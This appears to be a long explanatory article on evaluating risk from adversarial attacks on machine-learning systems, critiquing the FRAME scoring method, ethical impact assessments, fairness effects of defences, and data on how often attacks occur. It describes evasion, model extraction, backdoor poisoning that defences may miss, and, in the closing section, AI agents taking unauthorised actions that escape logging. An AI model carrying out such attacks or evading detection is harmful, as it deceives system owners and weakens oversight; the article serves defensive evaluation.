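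Published attacks are a biased sample, since researchers have more reason to write up an attack that worked than one that failed. The researchers also usually had direct access to a model, without the delays and suspicious moderators that an attacker posing as a buyer would face.

The extraction adds errors of its own. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand, gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8, and regard this as confirmation that the process works. This is accurate enough to show broad trends, but it leaves considerable room for error in a figure that is used directly in a multiplication. The average also doesn't show whether the errors were harmless, such as a wrong conference name, or harmful, such as a defence's success rate recorded as the attack's.

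### From likelihood to a final score

The program multiplies the rescaled feasibility by the success rate to get a likelihood for digital attacks, and does the same for physical ones:

L = N × success rate.

It then combines the two:

overall L = 1 − (1 − L for digital attacks) × (1 − L for physical attacks).

This is the usual formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. If only digital attacks are possible, the overall likelihood equals the digital likelihood. With a rescaled feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.7, the likelihood is 0.56.

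The likelihood leaves out how often anybody will attempt the attack, so a value of 0.56 does not mean that the shop has a 56% chance of suffering it this year. It also isn't quite the chance that one attempt succeeds, because a rescaled logarithm is not a probability.

For impact, the program uses the owner's answers about damage. The paper prints the formula as the product of (1 − severity) for every kind of damage the attack causes. This must be a mistake. With severities of 0.9 and 0.5, it gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and raising the severities would make the result even smaller. An attack with the worst possible damage would have an impact of zero. Shapira and colleagues write directly below the formula that impact increases with both the number and the severity of the harms, which is what happens if the product is subtracted from 1:

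impact = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₚ).

The same severities now give 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The published results support this reading, because the owners of the review system were most worried about attacks on integrity, and those attacks ranked highest.

The final score multiplies likelihood by impact and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × overall L × impact.

For the example, the score is 10 × 0.56 × 0.95 = 5.32. The printed impact formula would have made it 0.28.

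The shop can improve on this if it has tested the attack. In the earlier example, 30 of its testers' 100 misleading reviews reached the top. Replacing the published success rate of 0.7 with the shop's own 0.3 lowers the score from 5.32 to 2.28. FRAME may be most useful for choosing which attacks to test first, with each test result then replacing an estimate.

Shapira and colleagues introduced the logarithm to stop extreme values from dominating, which is a reasonable aim, but it can reverse the order of attacks even when the score is used only for ranking. In the earlier example, feasibilities of 0.5 and 0.05 were rescaled to 1 and 0.5. If success rate times impact is 0.4 for the easier attack and 0.9 for the harder one, their FRAME scores are 4.0 and 4.5, so the harder attack ranks first. Without the rescaling, the products would be 0.2 and 0.045, and the easier attack would be ahead by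 more than four to one.

It also means that a manager can't treat the score as an amount, for example by multiplying 5.32 by $400,000 to get an expected loss for the risk register. An attack with a score of 6 isn't necessarily twice as risky as one with a score of 3.

### The scores for the review system

When Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to the real shop's review system, they chose the false buyer as the threat actor. The table shows the five highest scores before and after adversarial retraining, a defence in which developers train the model on examples of attacks. (One chart in the paper puts the wrong names beside the original scores. The names here follow the paper's text, which also agrees with its chart for the retrained model.)

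| Attack | Property at stake | Score | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by posting variations of a review and watching where they appear | Integrity | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion by preparing reviews on a substitute model | Integrity | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system with reviews refined by timing how long they take to appear | Availability | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system with reviews prepared on a substitute model | Availability | 2.737 | 2.737 |
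| Copying the model by observing how it ranks reviews | Privacy | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The ranking looks sensible because the false buyer can easily try different wordings and see the results, and a misleading review at the top does more damage than a delay. The system's owners agreed and added that users or administrators would probably notice a slowdown quickly. The third decimal place in the scores means very little because they are based on verbal answers and approximate success rates.

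The scores after retraining are less reliable. Shapira and colleagues multiplied each attack's old score by its success rate against retrained models, which was 0.3 for both evasion attacks. But the old score already included a success rate, so the new score includes both rates.

In the example with a score of 5.32, if retraining lowers the success rate from 0.7 to 0.3, the paper's method multiplies the original score by the new rate, which gives 5.32 × 0.3 = 1.60. Recomputing the score with 0.3 in place of 0.7 gives 10 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 2.28. If retraining had no effect and the success rate stayed at 0.7, the score should not change, but the paper's method would lower it to 3.72.

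For the review system, the error could change which attack ranks first. Physical attacks don't apply to an online review page, and feasibility and impact are each at most 1, so the original success rate behind the score of 5.984 must have been at least about 0.6. Recomputing the score with a rate of 0.3 gives between 1.8 and 3.0. At the upper end of that range, evasion would still rank above the attacks that slow the system down, and a team that had moved on to those would have done so too early.

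The new success rate is also uncertain. It comes from published tests of retraining, and defences have often done much worse against attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

### How well the tests support FRAME

Besides the review model, Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on a malware detector for email, a system that steers traffic in a mobile phone network, a model that ranks images by quality, a system that directs a satellite's beams, and a model that judges whether products are relevant to a search.

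The range of systems is a strength because the rankings differed between systems in ways that made sense. Attacks on the satellite system scored high, with the top three at 7.389, 6.41 and 6.35, because the system has to make decisions in real time. Privacy was unusually important for the email system because its messages are sensitive and regulators set rules for handling them.

The developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in its questionnaire. The program ranked the attacks, and the same people then said whether they agreed that the top five were the most serious. Then three experts in adversarial machine learning discussed each system together and completed a questionnaire about the results. Across the six systems, the individual attack scores received an average of 9.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and the attacks received an average of 8.9 for relevance. For the review model,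 the averages were 8.8 and 8.4.

These ratings are high, but the experts saw FRAME's output before judging it. People who read a plausible list with scores tend to find reasons to agree with it, and might have called a somewhat different list equally accurate. The three experts also answered as a group, so their ratings reflect one shared opinion for each system, not three independent ones.

The owners' agreement is even weaker evidence, because the list reflected what they had told the program about how bad each kind of damage would be. If they had misunderstood the risk, they would probably have agreed with a list that repeated their mistake.

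The detailed ratings covered only the five highest-ranked attacks, so they can't show how often FRAME ranks a serious attack below the top five. The experts noticed that the questionnaire had no question about how many queries an attack needs, even though a monitoring system is more likely to catch an attacker who sends thousands.

In a more demanding test, the experts would rank the attacks before seeing any scores. They could also rate two lists for each system, one from FRAME and a copy with some attacks reordered, without knowing which was which. If they gave both lists a 9, the rating would be little evidence that FRAME's order is right.

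Neither test would show whether the experts were right. To find that out, somebody has to attack the systems. The shop could do this on a small scale by picking one attack each from the top, middle and bottom of its list and trying them on a private copy of the model. If the attack from the bottom turned out to be the easiest to carry out and the most likely to succeed, the shop would know not to rely on the rest of the ranking.

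## The view that evaluation should start from the people affected

Even an accurate ranked list of attacks leaves out harm that happens when nobody attacks. Tan and colleagues give the example of a slightly inaccurate program that scores students' writing. Its mistakes matter little if it only gives feedback on ungraded homework, but if it marks a national exam, the same mistakes can keep a student off the university course they wanted.

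Many people in AI ethics would therefore start an evaluation by asking whom the system could harm and whether those people had any say in its use. Tan and colleagues count it as a risk in itself if people can't opt out of a system, or if it gives an organisation more power over the public without giving the public more power over the organisation. They describe public services that replace human staff with automated agents trained on the standard form of a language. The people who most need welfare may speak only a colloquial form, so they may lose access to it. A security test could find nothing wrong, because no secrets have leaked and the service is running.

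*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the "AI user", such as a loan officer, from the "AI impacted subject", such as the person applying for the loan. The sellers at the online shop are AI impacted subjects because the review-scoring model affects their income, but they neither run it nor chose it.

### Harm from a system that works as designed

The review site Yelp shows how a system like the shop's can disadvantage people without an attack. Its software moves some reviews to a less visible page, based on conflicts of interest, solicitation, reliability and usefulness. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) compared about 707,000 reviews that Yelp recommended with about 179,000 that it did not. Reviews by people with few friends and few earlier reviews on the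 site were more likely to end up on the less visible page. This held after the researchers allowed for a review's length, spelling mistakes, positive or negative tone, and estimated chance of being fake.

The result is an association, so it doesn't prove that Yelp's software penalises newcomers for being new. It is statistically significant, but with almost 900,000 reviews even a small difference would be significant.

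The filter is also partly a defence. People who sell fake reviews open new accounts, so distrusting new accounts makes sense, but it also harms honest newcomers. Singhal and colleagues describe three ideas of fairness that can conflict. Yelp wants an accurate filter, reviewers want others to see what they wrote, and businesses want fake and low-quality reviews gone. A security evaluator who measured only how many fakes got through would have adopted Yelp's and the businesses' ideas of fairness without noticing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Your Reviewers Being Treated Equally?* that detectors of suspicious reviewers can be less accurate for some groups of reviewers than for others, so the burden may also fall unevenly in other ways.

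### How an ethical impact assessment proceeds

An ethical impact assessment is a structured review of what a system could do to people and their rights. Felländer, Rebane and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI*, developed one called DRESS-eAI, which treats society as the primary stakeholder. They tried it on a model that profiled job seekers, using 64 features to predict how far each person was from the labour market. A set of rules then put the person into one of three categories, and case workers could change the category. An early concern was discrimination against groups such as foreign-born women.

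The assessment has six phases. In the first, the assessors describe the system, its purpose and its main stakeholders. In the second, staff in eight roles, from engineers to human resources, answer a survey of more than 150 questions. One question is whether anybody has tested the model's results for fairness across the groups it affects, and the possible answers are "yes", "in progress", "not sure" and "no".

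Workshop participants then turn the weak points into scenarios, which the assessors rank by likelihood and severity. For the job-seeker model, the assessors found nine scenarios that were likely and could severely affect people. In the fourth phase, the organisation chooses remedies and gives each risk an owner. It then collects feedback from stakeholders and finally repeats the survey to see whether anything has improved.

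Felländer and colleagues modelled their procedure on ISO 31000, so it resembles the ones for security and business risk. It differs mainly in what counts as harm. They use eight categories of harm, each tied to a right, and the three security properties only partly cover these categories.

| Risk in DRESS-eAI | Right | Nearest security property | What that property misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy intrusion | Privacy | Confidentiality | A company that uses data without consent but never leaks it |
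| Amplified discrimination | Fair treatment | None | Unequal decisions that follow the design exactly |
| Violation of autonomy | Autonomy | None | Manipulation by the operator |
| Social exclusion and segregation | Inclusion | None | People whom the rules leave out |
| Harm to safety | Physical safety | Integrity or availability | Injuries from a poorly developed system |
| Harm to security of information | Security of information | Confidentiality | Little |
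| Misinformation and disinformation | To be informed | Integrity | Falsehoods that the operator means to spread |
| Prevention of access to public service | Access to public services | Availability | A working service that turns people away |

The method gives the people affected less of a say than its aims suggest. The organisation's own staff fill all eight roles in the survey. Stakeholders give feedback in the fifth phase, after the organisation has chosen its remedies. Felländer and colleagues developed their categories with 18 organisations, including two human rights groups, but none was an association of job seekers or welfare claimants. They acknowledge that self-assessment can wrongly confirm its own effectiveness, and they collect qualitative feedback as a partial check.

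An ethical assessment can miss security risks, as in their second case, a planned system for detecting tax fraud. The findings include biased data, unclear accountability and an inability to monitor AI systems. They don't cover people who change their transactions to avoid detection, which a security evaluator would probably have asked about first. A year later, the organisation had an ethics policy and a plan for a steering committee. Like the ratings of FRAME, this is evidence that the organisation found the exercise useful, but it doesn't show that fewer people came to harm.

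### Whether the attacker is in the wrong

Some critics object to the vocabulary of security itself. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point to a 2019 programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA wanted machine learning to be "incapable of being deceived", and ask who would be doing the deceiving. In a threat model, anyone who interferes with a system is an attacker, which can include a protester hiding from an authoritarian government's face recognition.

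Proponents of this view describe three attacks that could serve good ends. Someone could use membership inference to find out whether a face recognition company had trained on their photograph, and so whether they could sue. A photographer at a protest could alter pictures slightly before posting them so that software would not recognise the people in them. If a lender keeps its model secret, attacks that extract the model may be one of the only ways to learn whether it takes race or gender into account. Defences against these attacks would also block these uses.

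Defences may also lead to more intrusive surveillance. In a hypothetical scenario that Albert and colleagues describe, protesters cover their faces and the state adopts software that can handle masks. The protesters switch to specially patterned clothes and then glasses, and the state abandons face recognition and identifies them by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues concede that the scenario may seem far-fetched, but every technique in it already existed in published research.

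The argument appears in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, from Gupta's institute. A summary of the paper there urges people who build robust systems to consider whom they are making the system safe for and what is lost in doing so.

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, then looked for evidence of these attitudes among researchers. They read the 88 broader impact statements that came with papers on adversarial machine learning at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that asked for such statements in 2020. In 62 statements, the researchers treated robustness as good whatever the system was for. In 38, they treated attackers as bad and defenders as good, while 8 rejected that view and 42 took no position. Albert and colleagues conclude that most of these researchers hold both assumptions. Their count supports this for robustness but not for attackers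 and defenders, since 38 is less than half of 88. The statements are also weak evidence of the researchers' values, because 58 of them mainly repeated the paper's conclusions.

A security specialist could reply that anyone can exploit a weakness. Software that can identify a masked benefit fraudster can also identify a masked protester. Membership inference can help a claimant sue, but it can also reveal a patient's diagnosis. This reply rests on a premise in the critics' own paper, that face recognition can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) supports attacks for humanitarian ends, provided they introduce no new kinds of harm to society. That condition is hard to meet for a published technique, because its inventor can't choose who uses it.

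The second part of the reply is that deciding whether to deploy a system is separate from deciding how to secure it. Tan and colleagues list the risk from a system's intended use separately from the risk that it fails on hostile inputs. If the police should not scan crowds at protests, leaving the scanner easy to fool is a poor remedy, because it protects only people who own glasses that fool it, and only until the next update. A ban protects everyone in the crowd. Several US municipalities had banned their police from using face recognition by 2020.

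This is convincing where somebody can refuse to deploy the system. Protesters in an authoritarian state can't, and a company that hardens the state's scanner is helping the state use it, whatever the company thinks of the decision to deploy it. Decisions about deployment and security also affect each other. After the job-seeker assessment, the organisation made its system harder to misuse, and Felländer and colleagues report that it could then use the system more widely. So the question of whether to deploy should come first, and should be asked again whenever a defence makes a new use practical.

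The recommendations in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* are mostly consistent with starting from the people affected. The paper recommends that vendors refuse customers with poor human rights records and not help anyone harden a system against people defending their civil liberties. It also recommends that products log the attacks against them, but this could backfire because a log of attempts to evade face recognition could be used to identify protesters. The paper acknowledges that voluntary measures like these have had limited success in controlling the spyware trade.

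### Unequal protection

Combining the two approaches matters most when an attack or a defence affects some groups more than others. Neither an average attack success rate nor an ordinary fairness test shows such differences.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call the problem "robustness bias". A classifier has a decision boundary, where its answer changes, and inputs close to the boundary are easier to push across. For an attacker who can move an input by a distance τ,

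robustness bias = |share of the group farther than τ from the boundary − same share for everyone else|,

counting only inputs that the model classifies correctly. In their illustration, a model is 100% accurate for two groups, but an attacker can change its answer for 70% of one and 30% of the other. The shares out of reach are 30% and 70%, so the bias is 0.4. A fairness audit that compared accuracy would have found no difference at all.

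In another of their examples, a model guesses age from photographs. A small change to a picture of a Black woman altered the model's answer, but a change of the same size to a picture of a white man did not. Two pictures prove little about the groups, but the researchers report that models were less robust for some subgroups, including some defined by race or gender, in almost all the cases they tested. Their measurements are estimates, because nobody can directly calculate the distance to the decision boundary in a deep neural network.

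A defence can itself create a gap between groups. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. They used about 16,000 images, in which blond men were the rarest group, and poisoned 1% of the training set with a backdoor. They then applied EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes training images that look like outliers. To isolate its effect on rare groups, they also ran one version that never removed the rare images and another that removed them as early as possible. They averaged their results over three runs.

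| Rare images | Backdoor success | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never removed | 0.3% | 93.9% | 54.8% |
| Treated as EPIc normally would | 0.1% | 94.0% | 40.5% |
| Removed as early as possible | 0.0% | 93.7% | 34.8% |

The normal EPIc defence does very well by the usual measures, since it stops the backdoor and overall accuracy stays at 94%. But accuracy for the worst-off group is about 14 percentage points lower than with the version that spares rare images, because EPIc doesn't distinguish unusual photographs from poisoned ones.

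Methods for helping rare groups can also make poisoning attacks more effective. One such method trains a model, finds the images it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. Poisoned images are also hard to learn, so they get extra weight too. In a test on the full set of photographs, the backdoor worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned images out of the extra weighting. Combining methods for helping rare groups with defences against poisoning didn't solve the problem.

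Blond men are a convenient test group rather than a disadvantaged one, so the size of the gap may be quite different for groups such as patients from an ethnic minority. The same cause is likely to produce a gap with any defence that discards unusual-looking data.

Security and fairness don't always conflict. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) attacked two simple models that predict income. The attacks widened the gap between how often men and women received a favourable prediction. Training on attacked examples removed 85.7% of that widening in one model and 89.5% in the other. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites work in which the same kind of training increased differences in accuracy between classes. Both findings can be true because Rivas and Frank measured the damage an attack adds. An evaluator therefore has to test for both effects.

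Some attacks deliberately target one group. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), researchers corrupted the lung cancer labels of male patients only. As they corrupted more labels, a measure of the gap in error rates between the sexes rose close to 1. When they first removed information about sex from the data derived from the scans, the measure never exceeded 0.046. This fairness technique therefore also defended against poisoning, although a small gap could mean that the model had become equally bad for everyone.

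### The impact step for the shop, rewritten

The shop counted only its own $400,000 in its risk register. An evaluator who starts from the people affected would add buyers, sellers and reviewers, and ask what happens to each of them without an attack and how the defence affects them.

| Who | A false review reaches the top | Nobody attacks | The shop accepts reviews only from confirmed buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
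| Buyers | Worse purchases | Useful reviews in an unusual style are hard to find | Fewer reviews to read |
| Honest sellers | Sales go to a dishonest rival | An unfair but well-written review stays at the top | New sellers collect reviews more slowly |
| Honest reviewers | Their reviews move down the page | The model marks down people who write differently | People who received the product as a gift can't post |
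| The shop | Refunds, lost sales and staff time | Little, unless people complain | $25,000 a year |

Research on fake reviews can help fill in the first column. For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2022), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had 10,000 people in Britain choose among five products on a site that resembled Amazon. One product was worse than the others and one was better. The 2023 version of the paper reports that fake reviews made people more likely to choose worse products, and estimates the loss at about $0.12 per dollar spent. At that rate, the $300,000 loss to buyers assumed earlier would require $2.5 million of spending on the affected products, which the shop can check against its sales records.

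*Misinformation and Mistrust* reports simulations of Amazon's marketplace in which fake reviews moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones. When it measures the harm, the shop should count the honest sellers' lost profit rather than their lost sales, and it has no reason to subtract the dishonest sellers' gains.

Suppose a successful attack costs buyers $300,000 after any refunds, honest sellers $80,000 in profit, and the shop an average of $80,000, because only one attack in five comes to light. The new control lowers the yearly likelihood from 15% to 5%, so it saves

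0.10 × ($300,000 + $80,000 + $80,000) = $46,000 a year.

That is well above its $25,000 cost. But suppose new sellers also lose $30,000 a year in profit, because the control stops customers who know their products from elsewhere from reviewing them. The total cost is then $55,000, and the control does more harm than good. The control lowers the yearly likelihood of an attack by ten percentage points, so only a tenth of the attack's harm counts here, while the harm from the defence happens every year and counts in full.

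The assessment should also record the largest loss to any one person as well as the total, because a $30,000 loss spread over 300 sellers is a nuisance but could close a business if it fell on one. The shop can't learn these figures from its engineers, so it should ask sellers and reviewers before it chooses a control. They may suggest a cheaper one, such as labelling reviews from unconfirmed buyers instead of refusing them.

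The attack test needs only a small addition. Along with their 100 misleading reviews, the testers could post 100 honest ones, half from new and half from established accounts, and record how many of each the shop's defences push down the page.

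## Whether the likelihood of an attack can be known

Every calculation for the online shop, including the one that counted buyers' and sellers' losses, used the same guess of a 15% yearly chance of a harmful attack. That guess depends partly on how many attempts strangers will make, which tests on a copy of the model can't measure. Sceptics doubt that anyone can know this number in advance. If they are right, an evaluator can still test defences but can't reliably predict which attack will cost the most.

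### Why the number of attempts matters

A fuller version of the arithmetic splits the yearly loss into four factors:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × chance of escaping detection × loss.

The formula assumes that somebody stops a detected attack before it does harm. Suppose an insurer uses a model to screen claims. In attack A, a customer edits a photograph of a damaged car so that the model approves an inflated claim. In attack B, a criminal group corrupts the training data so that the model approves a whole class of false claims. The figures are invented.

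| | A: edited photographs | B: corrupted training data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chance of escaping detection | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Loss | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss per attempt | $6,000 | $80,000 |
| Attempts per year | 50 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Expected yearly loss | $300,000 | $40,000 to $400,000 |

A costs the insurer more than seven times as much as B at the low end of the range, but B costs a third more than A at the high end. The ranking reverses at 3.75 attempts a year, although the model, the defences and the size of the loss stay the same.

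The insurer can investigate the other three factors itself. It can test the model with edited photographs, send some to its own staff without warning to see how many they catch, and look up the cost of past fraud. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström et al., 2020) suggests that red teams can help assess how likely an attack is. But a red team attacks because its employer asks it to, so its work reveals very little about how often criminals will try.

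The insurer's own history may not help much either. If attempts arrive independently at a steady rate, one year without any is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to three a year, which would be just enough evidence to rank A above B. But if the insurer notices only one attempt in five, the upper limit rises to 15 a year, and it would need four years without noticing an attempt to rule out a rate of 3.75.

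### Two methods for putting probabilities into tests

Two papers from the German company neurocat add probabilities to robustness tests. In the earlier one, written with Volkswagen, Schwerdtner and colleagues have the deployer state which disturbances will affect the model's inputs, how strong they will be, and how likely each one is. Their example is a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that an attacker has altered a street sign.

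Testers run the model on many samples of each disturbance and score the damage its answers would do. The average damage under one disturbance is a "key risk indicator". The overall risk is a weighted average of these indicators:

risk = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₙρₙ,

where each ρ is an indicator, each α is the weight for how likely that situation is, and the weights add up to 1.

The weights can change which model looks safer. Suppose one model makes mistakes on 10% of foggy images and 60% of attacked ones, and a second makes mistakes on 15% and 20%. If 0.1% of images are attacked and the rest are foggy, the risks are about 10% and 15%, so the first model is safer. A plain average of the two error rates gives 35% for the first model and 17.5% for the second, which makes the second look safer. The two models are equally risky when attacks make up about 11% of the images.

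Schwerdtner and colleagues tried their method on 20 image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They changed the brightness and contrast, added shadows, rotated the images, and added random noise, artificial rain and artificial fog. They also ran three published attacks. They counted damage as whether the classifier changed its answer. Training on noisy or altered images helped about equally against random noise and attacks, while a different training objective helped only against attacks.

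This is useful for finding out why a model fails. But the final score was a plain average of all the indicators, so the experiment did not test the likelihood weights. The paper also doesn't explain how a deployer would arrive at a figure like 0.1%. The method does store each test result separately, so a deployer who changes the likelihood estimate can recalculate the risk without running the model again.

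Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, concentrate on the two middle factors of the expected loss:

probability of damage = chance of success × chance that nobody detects the attack, given that it succeeds.

They treat the loss as constant and leave out the number of attempts, as FRAME's likelihood also does.

For each image, the tester runs several attacks and keeps the smallest change that fools the model, because an attacker would expect small changes to be harder to notice. People then inspect a sample of the altered images, and the tester fits a curve that relates the size of a change to the chance that people miss it. A company can reuse the curve for other models in the same application, so people don't have to inspect new images after every retraining. A typical robustness benchmark instead counts every successful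 change within a fixed limit, like the ε in robust accuracy.

The experiment compared four public classifiers on 200 images from CIFAR-10, using three attacks at eight strengths each. Each size in the table is the largest change to any colour value in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Probability of damage | Fooled within 2/255 | Fooled within 8/255 | Smallest change that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
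| Baseline, no special defence | 0.76 | 70% | 100% | 0.00018 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% | 0.00020 |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% | 0.00119 |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% | 0.00095 |

Klemenc and Trittenbach argue that fixed limits are unreliable because the results for 2/255 and 8/255 contradict each other, but those results differ only in which model comes second. Carmon-Semi comes first under both limits, as it does under the new method. A different model comes first only when models are compared by the smallest successful change, which depends on a single image. Since 8/255 is a common limit in benchmarks, an operator who had followed an ordinary benchmark would have chosen the same model as one who used the new method.

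The experiment also did not test whether people noticed the changes. Klemenc and Trittenbach assumed instead that a change is more likely to be noticed if it is large enough to fool more of the models being compared. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are included, which can reverse a ranking.

Suppose small changes fool model X on 20% of images, and medium changes fool it on no additional images. Small changes never fool model Y, but medium ones fool it on 30%. Large changes fool both models every time. In a comparison of just these two, X scores 0.18 and Y scores 0.225, so X looks safer. If the tester adds two weak models that resist small changes but always fail on medium ones, the scores become 0.19 for X and about 0.11 for Y, so Y looks safer, although neither model has changed. With a curve fitted to what people notice, the ranking of X and Y would not depend on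 which other models were tested.

Leaving out the number of attempts is reasonable when choosing between two models that would face the same attackers and the same losses, because that number multiplies both risks equally and can't affect which is lower. The insurer could use the method to choose between two models for screening photographs, but not to decide whether to protect against A or B, or how much to spend.

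### Interviews and surveys

To learn how often attacks are attempted, researchers have mostly asked the people who build and protect the systems. Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed a developer and a security specialist (sometimes the same person) at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Most were in the United States or Europe, many were in fields such as cybersecurity and health care, and none was a startup.

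Gupta and Galinkin cited this survey for the claim that 22 of 28 companies did nothing to secure their machine learning systems. The correct count is 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not give a usable answer. The figures are easy to confuse because the paper's introduction gives 25 of 28 as the number of organisations that lacked the right tools, and the paper separately counts 22 of 28 organisations in security-sensitive fields. The correction raises the proportion from 79% to 88%, but both figures measure preparation, and an unprepared organisation may never be attacked.

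Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Ten answers were poisoning, six were model stealing, and only two were ordinary evasion. (The answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one.) Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot notorious for posting racist messages on Twitter. If so, the ranking reflects how well known one incident was. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were the main threats and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

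Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022) came closer to measuring attacks. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to people who work with machine learning, recruiting through their own contacts, social media and direct messages in online communities, and received 139 completed forms. They asked whether respondents had ever experienced a circumvention of an AI system, and asked for a description.

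Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said that they had seen an attack on machine learning, but the figure based on their descriptions is much lower.

| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

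Three of the five attacks were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate. That leaves three fairly clear cases among 139 people. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to learn how to do better in it. In another, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they felt threatened by automation.

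The five cases are 3.6% of the 139 respondents. If the respondents had been a random sample of practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. But the sample was not random. Nine people declined after looking at the questionnaire, some because they had never encountered the problem, which would make attacks look more common than they are. Up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, which would make attacks look rarer.

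The insurer couldn't use 3.6% in its formula in any case, because the question covered a person's whole experience instead of one year, and the figure is a share of people instead of systems. The question was also about circumventions, which would exclude failed attempts and successes that nobody noticed.

Grosse and colleagues also asked how likely an attack was in the next 12 months. About 17% of respondents considered the likelihood high or very high, and about half considered it low or very low. Two people who answered "high" might have meant very different probabilities. The survey found no link between having experienced a circumvention and an organisation's size, its field, or how long it had used machine learning. With only 24 positive answers, it could easily have missed a moderate link, but for now an organisation can't use these characteristics to determine how likely it is to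 be attacked.

Organisations that had experienced circumventions also had more defences. They may have added these after an attack, or their monitoring may have revealed attacks that other organisations missed. If the second explanation is right, a company that starts looking for attacks will see its recorded attack rate rise even if attackers do nothing new.

More recently, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) also included interviews with industry professionals about the vulnerabilities that worry them. Its four hypotheses for these interviews are about people's backgrounds, how they learn about attacks, their employers' security policies, and obstacles such as time and money, but none is about how often attacks happen.

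### What incident collections can show

Public collections of incidents avoid relying on how worried people say they are. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues called for a searchable repository of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one that the US non-profit MITRE keeps for ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE ATLAS now fills that role, describing attack techniques and giving case studies, some of real attacks and some of researchers' exercises. An evaluator can use it to show that an attack is possible and to find techniques missing from a threat model.

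However, a list of cases can't show how often systems are attacked, because it leaves out the systems that nobody attacked. If ATLAS listed ten cases of poisoning and two of model extraction, poisoning might be five times as common, or it might just be easier to notice or more interesting to write about.

The AI Incident Database is larger and covers accidents and misuse as well as attacks. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counted 6,173 reports over eight years. Sean McGregor, who launched the database, writes in his abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that incidents in isolation offer "little insight into the probability of incident recurrence".

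McGregor uses self-driving cars to illustrate the missing information. Crashes can increase because the cars are becoming more dangerous or because there are more of them on the road. Telling these apart requires measuring the distance driven as well as the harm. For the insurer, the equivalent of distance might be the number of claims the model processes. Fifty edited photographs among 5,000 claims would mean something very different from 50 among 500,000 to an insurer about to double its business.

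Some organisations can already supply both numbers. ID.me, the identity-checking service, handled every submission itself, so it could compare the number of false faces it caught with the total number of submissions. Attacks like A, which happen often and leave a photograph behind, can probably be counted the same way, but attacks like B are much harder to count.

### Why attacks go unrecorded

In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on a May workshop about AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* gives several reasons why an organisation may have no usable record of an attack.

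Ordinary security software monitors networks, computers and user accounts. It may not capture a prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an AI agent, because these can happen without anyone breaking into a computer. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, since the same system can give different outputs in similar conditions. The records may belong to somebody else, such as the model's developer, a cloud provider or a reseller. Workshop participants wanted contracts that require suppliers to report incidents and preserve evidence.

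Organizations can also have good reasons not to keep records. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between saving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A hospital that stored every question its doctors asked a language model could investigate attacks much better, but it would also create another collection of private patient information that an attacker could steal.

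Poisoning and model extraction are especially easy to miss. According to The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an attacker may corrupt training data weeks or months before anyone sees unusual behaviour. The change in outputs can look like normal drift, in which a model gets worse because the world has changed since its training data was collected. In model extraction, the attacker uses the system as its owner intended, but sends more queries and chooses them more carefully. The insurer would therefore probably undercount B even if it kept excellent records of A.

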